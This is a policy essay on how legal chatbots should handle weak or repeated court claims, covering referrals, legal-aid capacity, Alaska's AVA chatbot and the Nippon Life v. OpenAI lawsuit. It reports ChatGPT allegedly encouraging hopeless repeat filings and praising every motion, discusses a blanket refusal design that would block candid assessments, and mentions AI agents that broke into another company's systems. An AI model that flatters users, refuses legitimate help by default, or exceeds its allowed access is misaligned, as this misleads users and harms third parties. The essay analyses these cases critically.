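The same step can be a nuisance for one user and a barrier for another, even when their claims are equally strong. Ten written questions might take a fluent typist fifteen minutes and someone with severe arthritis an entire afternoon. A person who reads little English may not understand what a "final order" is or know where to find one.

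Some of this is easy to fix. The chatbot can accept a photograph of a letter instead of typed answers, explain where a document usually comes from, and let people continue if they don't have it. In a case like Dela Torre's, "I never got a copy of the agreement" is useful information and shouldn't end the conversation.

The chatbot should ask about deadlines before adding any step, and drop waiting periods when time is short. Some users will invent a deadline to avoid the wait, but that only gets them a draft sooner, whereas a mistaken delay could permanently end someone's claim. English judges have long taken delay seriously. In a case cited by the UK Supreme Court, they found it unlawful for prison rules to make a governor hold back a prisoner's court application until the prison had finished its own investigation.

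Asking about the release or the last order helps both the user and the chatbot understand the claim, so it is close to a merit assessment. Waiting periods and volume limits make it harder for the user to act but don't help them understand the claim, so they are difficult to justify for people who haven't already been to court over the same matter.

One practical advantage of friction over warnings and opinions is that the provider can see where people stop. If many users leave when the chatbot asks for a document, the provider could have lawyers review a sample of the abandoned claims, with the users' permission, and count how many were good. It could also run a randomised trial like Twitter's, giving some users the extra step and sending others straight to the draft. The number of filings alone would be a poor measure of success, because employment claims fell by two-thirds without the remaining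 ones getting any stronger.

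## Referral to court self-help and legal aid

A chatbot can also refer the user to people who know the local court. Chatbots already make referrals. ChatGPT, for example, told Branden Deysel to consult a lawyer or a union representative. Whether a referral helps someone with a weak claim depends on what the staff there are allowed to say about the claim and whether they have time to discuss it.

### Information and advice

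Court self-help services explain procedure, hand out forms and often help people fill them in. *A Summer of Site Visits* (Frank, 2026) describes two days at the municipal court in Columbus, Ohio. People at the clerk's office asked which form they needed, when their deadline was and what would happen if they missed it. In the self-help centre, staff lawyers explained next steps to people with a wide range of problems. Many tenants in the eviction courtroom did not know where to stand, or whether they could raise problems such as mould.

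Staff try to answer such questions without advising anyone on their case. Legal information is roughly what they would tell anybody who asked, while legal advice applies the law to one person's facts and recommends what to do. The Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)* page makes this distinction for the court's chatbot, which answers questions about dividing up a dead person's property. AVA can explain procedures and identify forms, but it cannot tell users what to do, predict what will happen in their case or review a document they have drafted.

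If the homeowner with the unfinished bathroom goes to a self-help centre, staff can tell her how long people have to sue over a broken contract, which form to use and how to deliver the papers to the contractor. They usually won't say whether her text messages prove her case or whether the case is worth the filing fee. One reason is that the contractor may come to the same counter next week, and he would have reason to doubt the court's neutrality if its employees had told her she would win. Rules on unauthorized practice of law also make staff cautious.

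If a chatbot sends someone to a self-help centre to find out whether a claim is worth bringing, the staff will usually not tell them, but may well help them file it. A weak claim then reaches the court, and the person may take the help as a sign that the claim is sound.

Information alone is sometimes enough. If someone had told Deysel that his application had to arrive within 21 days, he could have checked that deadline against his own dates. Graciela Dela Torre needed more, because staff could have shown her the rule on reopening cases but could not have told her that her grounds didn't fit it.

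### Who can give an opinion

| Service | Who can use it | Will it say whether a claim is worth bringing? |
|---|---|---|
| Court self-help service | Usually anyone, on either side | Usually not |
| Legal aid organisation | People with low incomes and an eligible problem | Yes, if it has room |
| Limited-scope lawyer, hired for part of a case | Anyone who can pay for an hour or two | Yes |
| Law school clinic | People whose problem fits the clinic's subject | Yes, through supervised students |
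| Federal court help desk | People without lawyers in that court | Sometimes, but it mostly explains procedure |
| Citizens Advice, a network of British charities | Anyone, free of charge | Often, though complex cases may need a specialist |
| Acas, Britain's workplace conciliation service | Workers and employers | No, because it is neutral between them |

For many people who earn too much for legal aid, a limited-scope lawyer is the most useful referral, though an hour's advice can cost more than a small claim is worth.

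Federal help desks vary, and the one in the Northern District of Illinois, which includes Chicago, has changed over time. An older leaflet, the court's *Hibbler Memorial Pro Se Assistance Program*, offered help with cases "filed or to be filed". It promised information about the law "as it applies to the facts as you describe them", so people could get something close to a merit assessment before paying a filing fee.

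Volunteer lawyers now run the desk online under a different organisation, Uptown People's Law Center. The court's current description, *William J. Hibbler Memorial Pro Se Assistance Program Help Desk*, puts more emphasis on procedure. Volunteers explain court rules and the status of a person's case, and help prepare certain documents. They need some experience of federal practice but no expertise in a particular area of law, according to Chicago IP Litigation's *Learn More About Volunteering with the Hibbler Help Desk* (2026). A volunteer who has never handled an employment case can explain how to answer a motion to dismiss, but may be the wrong person to judge an age discrimination claim.

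Explaining the status of a case may do more to prevent repeated filings than giving an opinion on its merits. A volunteer with the docket open could have told Dela Torre with confidence that the judge had already ruled, while a chatbot may have to rely on what the user remembers.

### How much help there is

Legal aid organisations could give many people a proper opinion, but they have too few staff. According to the Legal Services Corporation's *The 2022 Justice Gap Study* (2022), people bring an estimated 1.9 million eligible problems a year to the organisations the Corporation funds, which turn away 49% of them. When these organisations do help, they have the resources to resolve the problem fully only 56% of the time. This means that about 29% of eligible requests get enough help and about 22% get some, but not enough. The study's press release, *Low-Income Americans Face Immense Justice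 Gap According to New Legal Services Corporation Report*, adds that the share turned away had not improved since 2005.

Those figures are from 2021 and cover only people who asked for help. Low-income Americans sought legal help for just a quarter of the problems that seriously affected them, and almost half of those who didn't seek it for at least one problem gave cost as a reason. A chatbot can help such people by telling them that free help exists.

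If chatbots refer many people to legal aid, they lengthen the queue without adding lawyers. Suppose an office can take 51 of every 100 requests, and chatbots send it 20 more. It would then turn away 69 of 120, or 58%, up from 49%. Some of the people chatbots referred would take places from people with better claims, unless the office could tell them apart quickly. A chatbot can reduce this problem a little by using the court's web pages to answer simple questions and referring only the people who need a lawyer's opinion.

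### What people do after a referral

The best evidence comes from people whose claims were almost all good. A Philadelphia charity could find volunteer lawyers for only about 25% of the low-income people who asked for help with a divorce, according to Harvard Law School's *Breaking up is hard to do*. Researchers therefore used a lottery to choose which of 311 people the charity would try to find a lawyer for (Greiner, Degnan and colleagues, *Using Random Assignment to Measure Court Accessibility for Low-Income Divorce Seekers*, 2021). The charity referred the others to self-help or low-cost services and offered to answer questions by telephone, according to an earlier version of the study, *Trapped in Marriage* (Degnan, Ferriss and colleagues, 2018).

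In a Philadelphia divorce study, 46% of the people referred to lawyers had ended their marriages through the proper court after three years, compared with 9% of those directed to self-help materials. Most of the self-help group never started a case. The National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Philadelphia divorce study finds representation makes big difference* (2018) reports that after 18 months, only 13.9% of them had a divorce case on record, compared with 54.1% of the other group. Vogt (2019) reports that just 5% of the self-help group got divorced without finding a lawyer or having their spouse start the case.

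These people's cases left the court little to decide, so they were not dropping weak claims. But the process involved compulsory waits, offices with short opening hours and paperwork that sometimes required a typewriter. According to *Till Death—or an Affordable Divorce—Do Us Part*, from the podcast Proof Over Precedent, the self-help materials were a manual of 60 to 100 pages, which people could read at a law library or at a web address that was not at first public.

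The trial compared getting a referral with getting a lawyer, so it does not show whether a referral was better than nothing. It also ended before chatbots were available, and they could now fill in most of those forms in an evening. The result is still worrying for anyone who sees a referral as a gentle way to filter out bad claims, because in this trial it left most people with good claims stuck.

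A referral to a lawyer at the courthouse may work much better. *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012) studied tenants facing eviction in a Massachusetts housing court. A lottery gave each tenant either an offer of full representation or a referral to a "lawyer for the day" programme. There was no statistically significant difference between the groups in who kept their homes. J-PAL's *Legal Representation and Housing Court Cases in the United States* suggests that the programme may have been unusually strong, or that the court's forceful mediators left either kind of lawyer little to do.

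*The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (2013), by the same researchers, reports a very different result from a Massachusetts district court. About two-thirds of tenants offered full representation kept their homes, compared with about one-third of those not offered it. In California, a study without random assignment found that help drafting a response to an eviction suit had no measurable effect on tenants' outcomes, according to a summary by LegalAidResearch. Drafting is the part of the work that chatbots do most easily, so this finding is a reason not to expect too much from a better document.

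These eviction studies all concern people defending themselves, and none counted weak claims that people decided not to bring. Self-help centres could count these by asking visitors what they plan to do, then checking the docket a few months later.

### Guidance from the tribunal itself

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which works mostly online, builds legal guidance into its filing process. It decides small claims of up to C$5,000, condominium disputes and some disputes over car accidents. People start with its Solution Explorer, a free tool where they answer simple questions and get legal information based on their answers, along with options such as a template letter to the other side. Anyone who still wants to file a claim gets the right application form.

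In the year to March 2025, people used the Solution Explorer 35,146 times and filed 8,806 claims, about 25 for every 100 uses, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report*. The ratio over the tribunal's whole history is lower, at about 18 claims per 100 sessions, based on the 59,740 claims and 334,702 sessions up to March 2026 listed on the tribunal's *About the CRT* page.

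The tribunal interprets the 25% figure as a sign that many people settled their disputes themselves. Some surely did, but the tool is anonymous, so the tribunal can't track anyone who leaves. Others may have abandoned good claims, realised that they needed a different court, or used the tool three times before filing once. The ratio also varies by type of dispute: about 28 per 100 for small claims and 14 per 100 for condominiums. Condominium owners may have weaker claims or be more reluctant to sue their neighbours.

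The tribunal's handling of misdirected claims is a more useful example. If staff think an application falls outside the tribunal's powers, they tell the applicant, who can withdraw it for a refund or explain why it belongs there and ask a tribunal member to decide. An applicant who goes ahead and is found to be wrong normally loses the fee. Only 207 applications, about 3%, ended this way in 2024/25. A chatbot can copy much of this by saying what looks wrong, making it easy to drop the claim, and leaving the decision to someone with the power to make it.

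But easy access has strained the tribunal. New claims rose 13% in a year while staffing lagged, and the average time to resolve a dispute increased from 208 days to 277.

In the United States, Free Law Project, the nonprofit Frank works for, is building something similar with courts in Ohio, Arizona and North Dakota. Users of its Litigant Portal can click through a series of questions or ask an AI assistant that draws on the court's own material. When Frank reviewed the traffic-ticket questions with Arizona court staff, they replaced "guilty" with "responsible", the word used at the hearing. They also added a route for people who have lost their ticket, which turned out to be common.

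### Alaska's chatbot

The Alaska Court System expected to build its AI chatbot, AVA, in three months. It took more than a year, and the court released it in January 2026. Wrong answers were a major reason for the delay, according to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* (2026). When testers asked where to get legal help, AVA suggested the alumni network of an Alaska law school, although the state has no law school.

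The team wrote 91 test questions but cut the list to 16 because checking the answers by hand took too long. Court Leader's Advantage's *February 17th, 2026, Court Leader's Advantage Podcast Episode* (2026) gives the number as 15. They kept some questions that AVA had got wrong, some complicated ones and some that people would probably ask often. The selection is sensible but small. If a chatbot answers 16 randomly chosen questions correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence. With 91 correct answers, the limit falls to about 3%. Language models could now do the first round of marking.

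Stacey Marz, who runs the court system's administration, had hoped that AVA would do what its self-help centre's staff do, but she lowered that goal because she was not confident that a chatbot's answers would be accurate and complete enough. *Chatbots for justice* (Runyon, 2025) reports that AVA's developers were testing GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in early 2025. Today's models are much better. It also reports that the developers of Beagle+, a legal information chatbot in British Columbia, reached 99% accuracy through repeated testing. But a more accurate AVA would still not tell people whether to file, because the court has decided that it shouldn't.

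Alaska's court also tried to write public guidance that sorted uses of AI into traffic-light categories by risk. Butler (2026), in *When courts meet GenAI*, reports that the team gave up because the same use could be safe in one case and risky in another. They instead trained clerks, librarians and self-help staff, so that people who bring in a chatbot's draft get a civil conversation about what the court requires. That training makes it more useful for a chatbot to refer people to them.

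### A better referral

"You may wish to contact a local legal aid organisation" leaves the user to find the office, learn whether they qualify and explain everything again. Suppose instead that a chatbot had replied like this when Dela Torre asked for yet another motion after the judge's ruling. The details of the help desk are invented:

> The judge refused to reopen your case on February 13, so I don't think another motion will help. You normally have 30 days from that order to appeal. The court's help desk can confirm the deadline and show you the right form, but it probably won't tell you whether you'd win. According to its page today, it's free for anyone without a lawyer and takes video appointments on Tuesdays and Thursdays. To find out whether your old lawyers did something wrong, you need a malpractice lawyer, and the state bar can suggest one who offers a short first consultation.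 I've written a one-page summary with the dates, the orders and the questions to ask each of them. Could you correct anything I've got wrong before you share it? If you haven't reached anyone by March 3, I can help you with the notice of appeal.

This referral matches each question to an office that can answer it and states what the help desk won't say. The return date matters most, because without one a person can wait for a call until the deadline has passed.

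A summary saves time at the first appointment, but the chatbot should give it to the user rather than send it to the office. Staff at a court's self-help centre are generally not the user's lawyers, so what they learn may not be confidential. AVA's users, for example, have to leave out personal information because the court keeps a transcript. The summary should present the facts as the user's account and attach the documents. If it opens with the chatbot's verdict that the claim is weak, a busy volunteer may accept that verdict without assessing the claim.

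Wrong details can do more harm than a link alone, as nearly happened to the Reddit user who received an invented court address. A chatbot should therefore take addresses, hours and eligibility rules from the office's own page, and say so if it can't find them.

### When the office is full

A critic could call referral a polite form of refusal. If a chatbot won't draft claims and sends users to an office that turns away half of eligible requests, it in effect refuses many of those users while appearing to help them. An open refusal might be better, since users would start looking elsewhere sooner.

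That is a good argument against referral as the only response. It is much weaker when the chatbot also gives its own assessment and offers to draft, because the user then loses nothing if nobody answers the phone. The Philadelphia trial also suggests that referral alone is not enough, since most people who received little more than a referral never filed.

The difference is larger when time is short. Few offices could have seen Dela Torre in the two days before her first deadline, so with only a referral she could have missed the chance to file. A referral with a draft would have left her as free to go to court as before. It would also have given her more information, as long as the chatbot didn't imply that a self-help centre would judge her claim.

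Providers can catch some mistakes with a program that compares, every night, the hours and telephone numbers a chatbot gives out with those on each office's website. It is harder to learn whether people got any help, but the chatbot can ask them a week later. Staff at the receiving offices will also notice when people turn up with a problem the office doesn't handle or an income that doesn't qualify, and providers could give staff an easy way to report these referrals.

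## What the law allows and punishes

A provider also has to consider which of these responses could get it sued. In the United States, the main worry is the rules against practising law without a licence, which are poorly suited to this problem. A chatbot is closer to breaking them if it tells the homeowner that her text messages prove her contract than if it gives her a blank form, although the opinion would help her much more.

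### Why an opinion is riskier than a form

States have not always reserved legal work for lawyers. Indiana's 1851 constitution let every voter practise law (Kalish, 2026, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*). In 1841, however, Illinois's highest court rejected a legal brief signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent, and described the licensing law as protection against "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". That worry is reasonable, but licensing can also prop up lawyers' earnings, as the Stanford law professor David Engstrom told Bayles (2026, *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use*).

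People can represent themselves, but a friend who writes their court papers may be breaking the law. Illinois courts define practicing law to include preparing court papers and "all advice to clients" on legal matters. Kalish thinks an unlicensed friend who gave Graciela Dela Torre the same help ChatGPT did would clearly have broken the law.

Courts have found software harder to classify. LegalZoom sells legal documents that its program fills in from customers' answers. In 2014 South Carolina's highest court ruled that this was not legal practice because the customers supplied the content, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025). But in *Janson v. LegalZoom*, a federal court in Missouri let customers sue over a similar service, reasoning that using a computer program instead of pen and paper "does not change the essence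 of the transaction."

The table roughly shows how these rules might apply to a chatbot. Courts have not yet decided most of these questions, and the answers will differ between states.

| Response | Risk under licensing rules | Why |
|---|---|---|
| General information or a blank form | Low | Everyone gets the same thing |
| Referral | Low | Someone else gives the advice |
| Asking for a date or document | Low | The risk begins when the chatbot comments on the answer |
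| Filling in a form from the user's answers | Disputed | The LegalZoom rulings point in different directions |
| Warning about this user's own risk of a penalty | Fairly high | It applies the law to one person's facts |
| Merit assessment | High | It is ordinary legal advice |
| Drafting a whole complaint | High in Illinois | The state's definition covers court papers |

Branden Deysel's late application shows how little can separate legal information from legal advice. Under an American licensing rule, a chatbot could safely have told him that the deadline was 21 days. If it had also subtracted the dates and told him that he had missed the deadline by two and a half years, it would have come closer to giving legal advice.

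Full drafting is risky too, so a provider that follows the Illinois definition strictly would give only general information. But a provider that has already decided to draft has a reason to leave out its opinion of the claim, because an opponent or regulator could object to that as well. If it does, the user gets a polished motion with no warning that the claim is weak.

Objections from regulators can be enough to stop a service. In 2023, the company DoNotPay planned to have AI whisper answers to people contesting traffic tickets in court, but it called off the plan after several state bars objected, according to Vyas in *Confidentiality of AI Conversations*.

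### Nippon's case against OpenAI

On March 4, 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago over the help ChatGPT had given Dela Torre. It makes three claims under Illinois law:

- **Tortious interference with a contract.** OpenAI knew about the settlement and intentionally induced Dela Torre to break it.
- **Abuse of process.** Dela Torre used court procedures to take revenge on Nippon, and OpenAI helped her.
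- **Unlicensed practice of law.** ChatGPT researched the law, gave her advice and wrote her court papers without a licence.

Nippon wants $300,000 for its costs and $10 million in punitive damages. It also wants the judge to stop OpenAI from helping Dela Torre and from practising law in Illinois. The ban on practising law could affect the most people, because if the judge applied the state's definition literally, ChatGPT could no longer assess or draft anyone's claim there, however strong.

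OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case on May 15. It argued that ChatGPT is not a person and does not have or use "any degree of legal knowledge or skill", according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. On this view, ChatGPT is a tool that predicts words, so it cannot know about a settlement or intend anyone to break it, and responsibility lies with its users. OpenAI added that whether Dela Torre's arguments were appropriate "was for the district court judge presiding over her cases to decide."

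That last argument is the familiar one that courts should decide whether a claim has merit. It is a fair reply to anyone who thinks ChatGPT should have refused to write her first motion. But it doesn't explain why ChatGPT allegedly encouraged her, since the judge would still have decided the case if ChatGPT had given her a candid opinion.

OpenAI also has more technical defences, which Houston Harbaugh's *When the Chatbot Reopens a Closed File* lists:

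- Illinois does not allow interference claims based on what someone did in an earlier lawsuit, and a legal privilege protects conduct connected with court filings.
- Asking a court to set aside a release does not break the contract.
- Abuse of process requires the misuse of something like an arrest or a seizure of property, and filing too many motions is not enough.
- Only licensed lawyers can sue over unlicensed practice, and Nippon is an insurer.

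Kalish accuses OpenAI of contradicting itself by praising ChatGPT as a tool that widens access to justice while describing it as a mere word predictor. The two descriptions are compatible, because a tool can be useful without intending anything, as a calculator is. OpenAI's harder problem is that the company itself can have intentions even if ChatGPT has none.

Nippon focused on this in its July 3 reply. It argued that a manufacturer is responsible for what its tool does, and that OpenAI showed its intent in how it trained the model. It cited rulings against, among others, the maker of a computer game cheating program and a website that generated demand letters to insurers. Nippon later pointed to OpenAI's own report on an incident in which its AI agents broke into another company's systems. OpenAI had called the agents "hyperfocused" on their goal, a description Nippon thinks hardly fits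 a word predictor.

Even if the judge accepts that a company can intend things through its software, Nippon still has to show that OpenAI knew about this particular settlement. Nippon alleges that OpenAI learned of it by monitoring conversations, but software that scans millions of chats for harmful content seems very different from an employee reading Dela Torre's release. Nippon also has to explain how she was both a vengeful litigant and someone whom a chatbot led astray. Both can be true, because an angry person is often easy to encourage. Dela Torre, who is not a party to the case, complained about the two descriptions in a notice she filed on July 8.

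A judge could dismiss the licensing claim without deciding whether a chatbot can practise law. Illinois has had a law against corporations practising law since 1917, but Nippon relied on an older statute aimed at unlicensed individuals. Kalish finds this odd, since the 1917 law is the obvious one to use against a company. The judge could dismiss the claim because Nippon chose the wrong statute or because Nippon isn't a lawyer.

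In July, Judge John Kness put the motion to dismiss on hold while the court considered moving the case to the judge handling Dela Torre's own lawsuits. The case was still pending when Kalish wrote about it on October 9, 2026.

Nippon's interference claim also gives providers a reason not to have their chatbots ask for the settlement agreement and the judge's last order. The claim depends on what OpenAI knew, and those documents would add to a provider's knowledge. But a chatbot that reads the agreement and explains why the motion will probably fail is hardly inducing anyone to file it. Under the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, giving honest advice to someone who asked for it is not improper interference. Candour may therefore be a provider's best defence to this claim, even though it strengthens the licensing claim.

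### Treating the chatbot as a defective product

Eran Kahana, the lawyer who criticised OpenAI for having no "refusal architecture", thinks Nippon should have sued over ChatGPT's design. In Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*, he argues that licensing laws are a poor fit because legislators wrote them with human impostors in mind. A claim for defective design needs only a foreseeable harm that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced. OpenAI had promoted ChatGPT's ability to pass the bar exam, so he thinks the company should have foreseen that people would rely on ChatGPT in lawsuits.

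Holding providers liable for the design of their systems has a practical advantage over holding them liable for each bad answer, which would make every conversation a potential lawsuit. A court can examine the safeguards once, and the ruling gives other companies a standard to meet.

Kahana's alternative design is a hard-coded refusal to draw legal conclusions about a user's case. This refusal would also have stopped ChatGPT from telling Dela Torre that her lawyer was mostly right.

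A court could instead compare ChatGPT with a chatbot that assessed the first motion candidly and declined to write the later subpoena. That design would probably have saved Nippon some money while still letting Dela Torre file her first motion. Product law would then encourage candid assessments, which licensing law discourages.

Kahana acknowledges that no court has yet applied product liability to generative AI in this context. Illinois also generally bars product liability claims for purely financial losses, and Nippon's $300,000 is mostly legal bills. A woman who lost a good claim because a chatbot invented a deadline would face the same difficulty.

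Another obstacle may be Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* compares Nippon's case with two cases that Meta lost in March 2026, and predicts that Nippon will use the same strategy of attacking a product's design instead of its content. It is uncertain whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's answers at all, since the provider's own model writes them.

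### What OpenAI's terms change

OpenAI's *Usage Policies*, updated on October 29, 2025, prohibit using its services to provide "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. ChatGPT continued to answer legal questions, although some people took the rule to mean it would stop. OpenAI said that the model's behaviour was unchanged and the rule was not new, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice*. The company's change log describes the update as a single set of policies for all its products, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* reports.

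Nippon alleges instead that OpenAI's terms allowed people to use ChatGPT for legal advice until that date, and that the late change shows OpenAI was complicit in the earlier advice. Kahana also treats the update as an admission, but dates it to October 2024. If OpenAI is right that the rule is older, Nippon loses the argument about timing, but it could argue that ChatGPT did something for Dela Torre that OpenAI had already prohibited.

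OpenAI's terms mainly move responsibility to the user. Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer, told Bloomberg Government that the terms make it harder to sue OpenAI for malpractice, because a malpractice claim needs some kind of agreement to give legal advice. Another lawyer, Oliver Roberts, said OpenAI might countersue a user for breaking the terms. He expects the policy to hurt people without lawyers most, because they will keep asking ChatGPT for legal advice anyway.

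The clause may not apply to people who ask about their own lawsuits, because it prohibits providing advice and they aren't providing any. Tom's Guide reads the rule as a warning not to use ChatGPT's answers to advise somebody else.

The terms also do little for the opposing party. Nippon never agreed to them, so they can't waive its right to sue. And a user who sees ChatGPT produce a detailed motion has little reason to think that OpenAI prohibits legal advice. Telling the user in the conversation that the motion is weak would protect both the user and the opponent better, but OpenAI's terms disclaim that kind of tailored advice.

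### Bans, conditions and free speech

When Nippon sued OpenAI, New York legislators were advancing a bill to stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. The bill would let affected users sue the company that runs the chatbot.

The ban's effect depends on what counts as posing. If it means claiming to be a lawyer, a chatbot could easily comply and still give a candid opinion. If it covers any answer a lawyer would normally give, assessments of a claim's merits would be among the first things a provider removed.

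Letting users sue could also make providers too cautious. If a judge fines a user for filing a hopeless motion, the user has an obvious loss and may blame the chatbot. Someone who drops a good claim because a chatbot misjudged it may never find out, and so is unlikely to sue. A provider that wanted to avoid lawsuits would therefore lean towards discouraging people from filing.

Colorado's courts are considering a different approach, set out in the Colorado Judicial Branch's *Outline of Issues* (2026). A subcommittee of their technology advisory committee drew up this working document in February 2026, and the courts have not adopted it as rules. The outline recommends that guidance on general-purpose chatbots focus on safer uses, clear limits and easy ways to check answers "rather than on formal or de facto prohibition." It also suggests exploring liability for the platform, not the user,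 where inaccurate legal guidance causes demonstrable harm.

Several of its conditions would support the responses in earlier sections. It calls for warnings about the specific task instead of generic disclaimers, and for a check that the system has enough facts before it answers. It also calls for systems to connect people with human help when a problem is too hard, and notes that "a disclaimer is not an effective referral." But it cautions against adding so many warnings and required steps that only sophisticated users benefit.

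The outline adds measures for tools built specially for self-represented people. A named lawyer could halt a feature that failed its accuracy checks, lawyers would regularly review a sample of answers, and the developers would try to link conversations to what later happened in court.

The outline would not by itself protect a provider from a licensing claim. Kahana proposes that outside reviewers certify legal AI before release, much as Apple reviews apps, and that certified developers face less liability. This scheme could keep developers from being penalised for candid assessments, as long as the reviewers tested whether the assessments were accurate instead of whether the system avoided giving them.

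The US Constitution may limit how far states can restrict legal advice from people who are not lawyers. In *Upsolve v. James*, a nonprofit wanted to train such people to give free advice to New Yorkers facing debt collection suits, mainly on how to fill in the court's standard answer form. In 2022 a federal judge blocked New York from enforcing its licensing rules against the programme, because giving advice is speech. In September 2025 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, set that order aside and sent the case back. It agreed that the rules restricted speech but held that the judge had applied too strict a test.

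Under the more lenient test, New York must show that its rules serve an important interest and don't restrict much more speech than necessary. The state has a good chance of winning, though few challengers would be more sympathetic than one offering free advice on a simple form.

A chatbot provider would have a weaker case than Upsolve. It charges many of its users, covers every area of law and can't promise that a trained person will give the advice. It would also have to persuade a court that a chatbot's output is protected speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to assume this at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's death. Providers could cite a 1967 case in which a court overturned the conviction of a man who had published a bestselling guide to estate planning without being a lawyer. But his readers all got the same book, so the ruling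 may not extend to a merit assessment, which is useful because it is about one person.

### Who else can read the conversation

Nippon knows that Dela Torre asked ChatGPT whether her lawyer was gaslighting her. It is unclear how Nippon found out, but Dela Torre complained in a court filing that the company was demanding her private login details, according to Bayles. Other litigants may have to hand over their conversations too.

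Attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications with a lawyer, could protect them. So could the work product rule, which covers material that people prepare for a lawsuit and protects their opinions and strategy more strongly than the facts they collect.

In early 2026, federal judges reached different results on whether attorney-client privilege and the work product rule protect material made with chatbots. In February, Judge Jed Rakoff in New York ruled that neither protected reports that Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of securities fraud, had generated with Anthropic's Claude. Rakoff's reasons were that Claude is not a lawyer, Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data, and Heppner's lawyers had not asked him to use Claude. On the same day, a magistrate judge in Michigan ruled in *Warner v. Gilbarco* that the work product rule did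 protect a self-represented woman's ChatGPT material. He reasoned that chatbots are "tools, not persons", so using one does not disclose anything to an opponent. A magistrate judge in Colorado later protected another self-represented plaintiff's material, but barred that plaintiff from uploading confidential information to a chatbot.

The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because Heppner had lawyers and acted without them, while the other two litigants were doing their own legal work. Those two rulings are encouraging for self-represented people in civil cases, but they came from magistrate judges and do not bind other courts. Colorado's outline describes the question as unsettled and calls for the state's supreme court or legislature to resolve it.

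A litigant with a good argument for protecting their chatbot conversations still has to know how to use it. Vyas describes how an opposing lawyer could question a litigant under oath and ask whether they had consulted ChatGPT about the case. If they say yes, the lawyer can request the conversations, and the litigant normally has 30 days to object. Vyas proposes that courts treat the litigant's questions and the chatbot's answers as protected opinion. If that fails, judges could still keep the conversations out of evidence as unfairly prejudicial.

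Without such protection, a candid assessment could become evidence against the person who asked for it. Suppose ChatGPT had told Dela Torre that her first motion had less than a one in ten chance of succeeding, and she had filed it anyway. Nippon could show the message to the judge. The message wouldn't prove much, because Rule 11 allows arguments that a person expects to lose. It might help her by showing that she had looked into the law before filing.

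The record would be more damaging by the twentieth motion. If a chatbot had told her that the judge had already ruled and that another motion would achieve nothing, she could hardly claim ignorance. Knowing this could support a finding that she was filing to harass Nippon, and it could increase the penalty.

That is probably fair to a litigant who is trying to exhaust an opponent. But a user whose chatbot called every motion excellent has a better record, because she can show the judge that she was sincere. Sincerity is no defence under Rule 11, but it may reduce her fine. Users who learn this have a reason to avoid asking a chatbot for its honest opinion. A cautious person with a good claim might also stop describing its weak points, which would make the chatbot's assessment less accurate.

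A chatbot can reduce the harm by choosing its words carefully. "You'll probably lose, but the argument is reasonable to make" is more accurate about many weak claims than "this is baseless", and much less useful to an opponent. Users also need a warning before they upload privileged documents. Dela Torre uploaded a letter from her own lawyer, and sharing such a letter with an outsider can end the privilege that protects it. The app would have to give this warning, because a chatbot usually sees the letter only after the upload.
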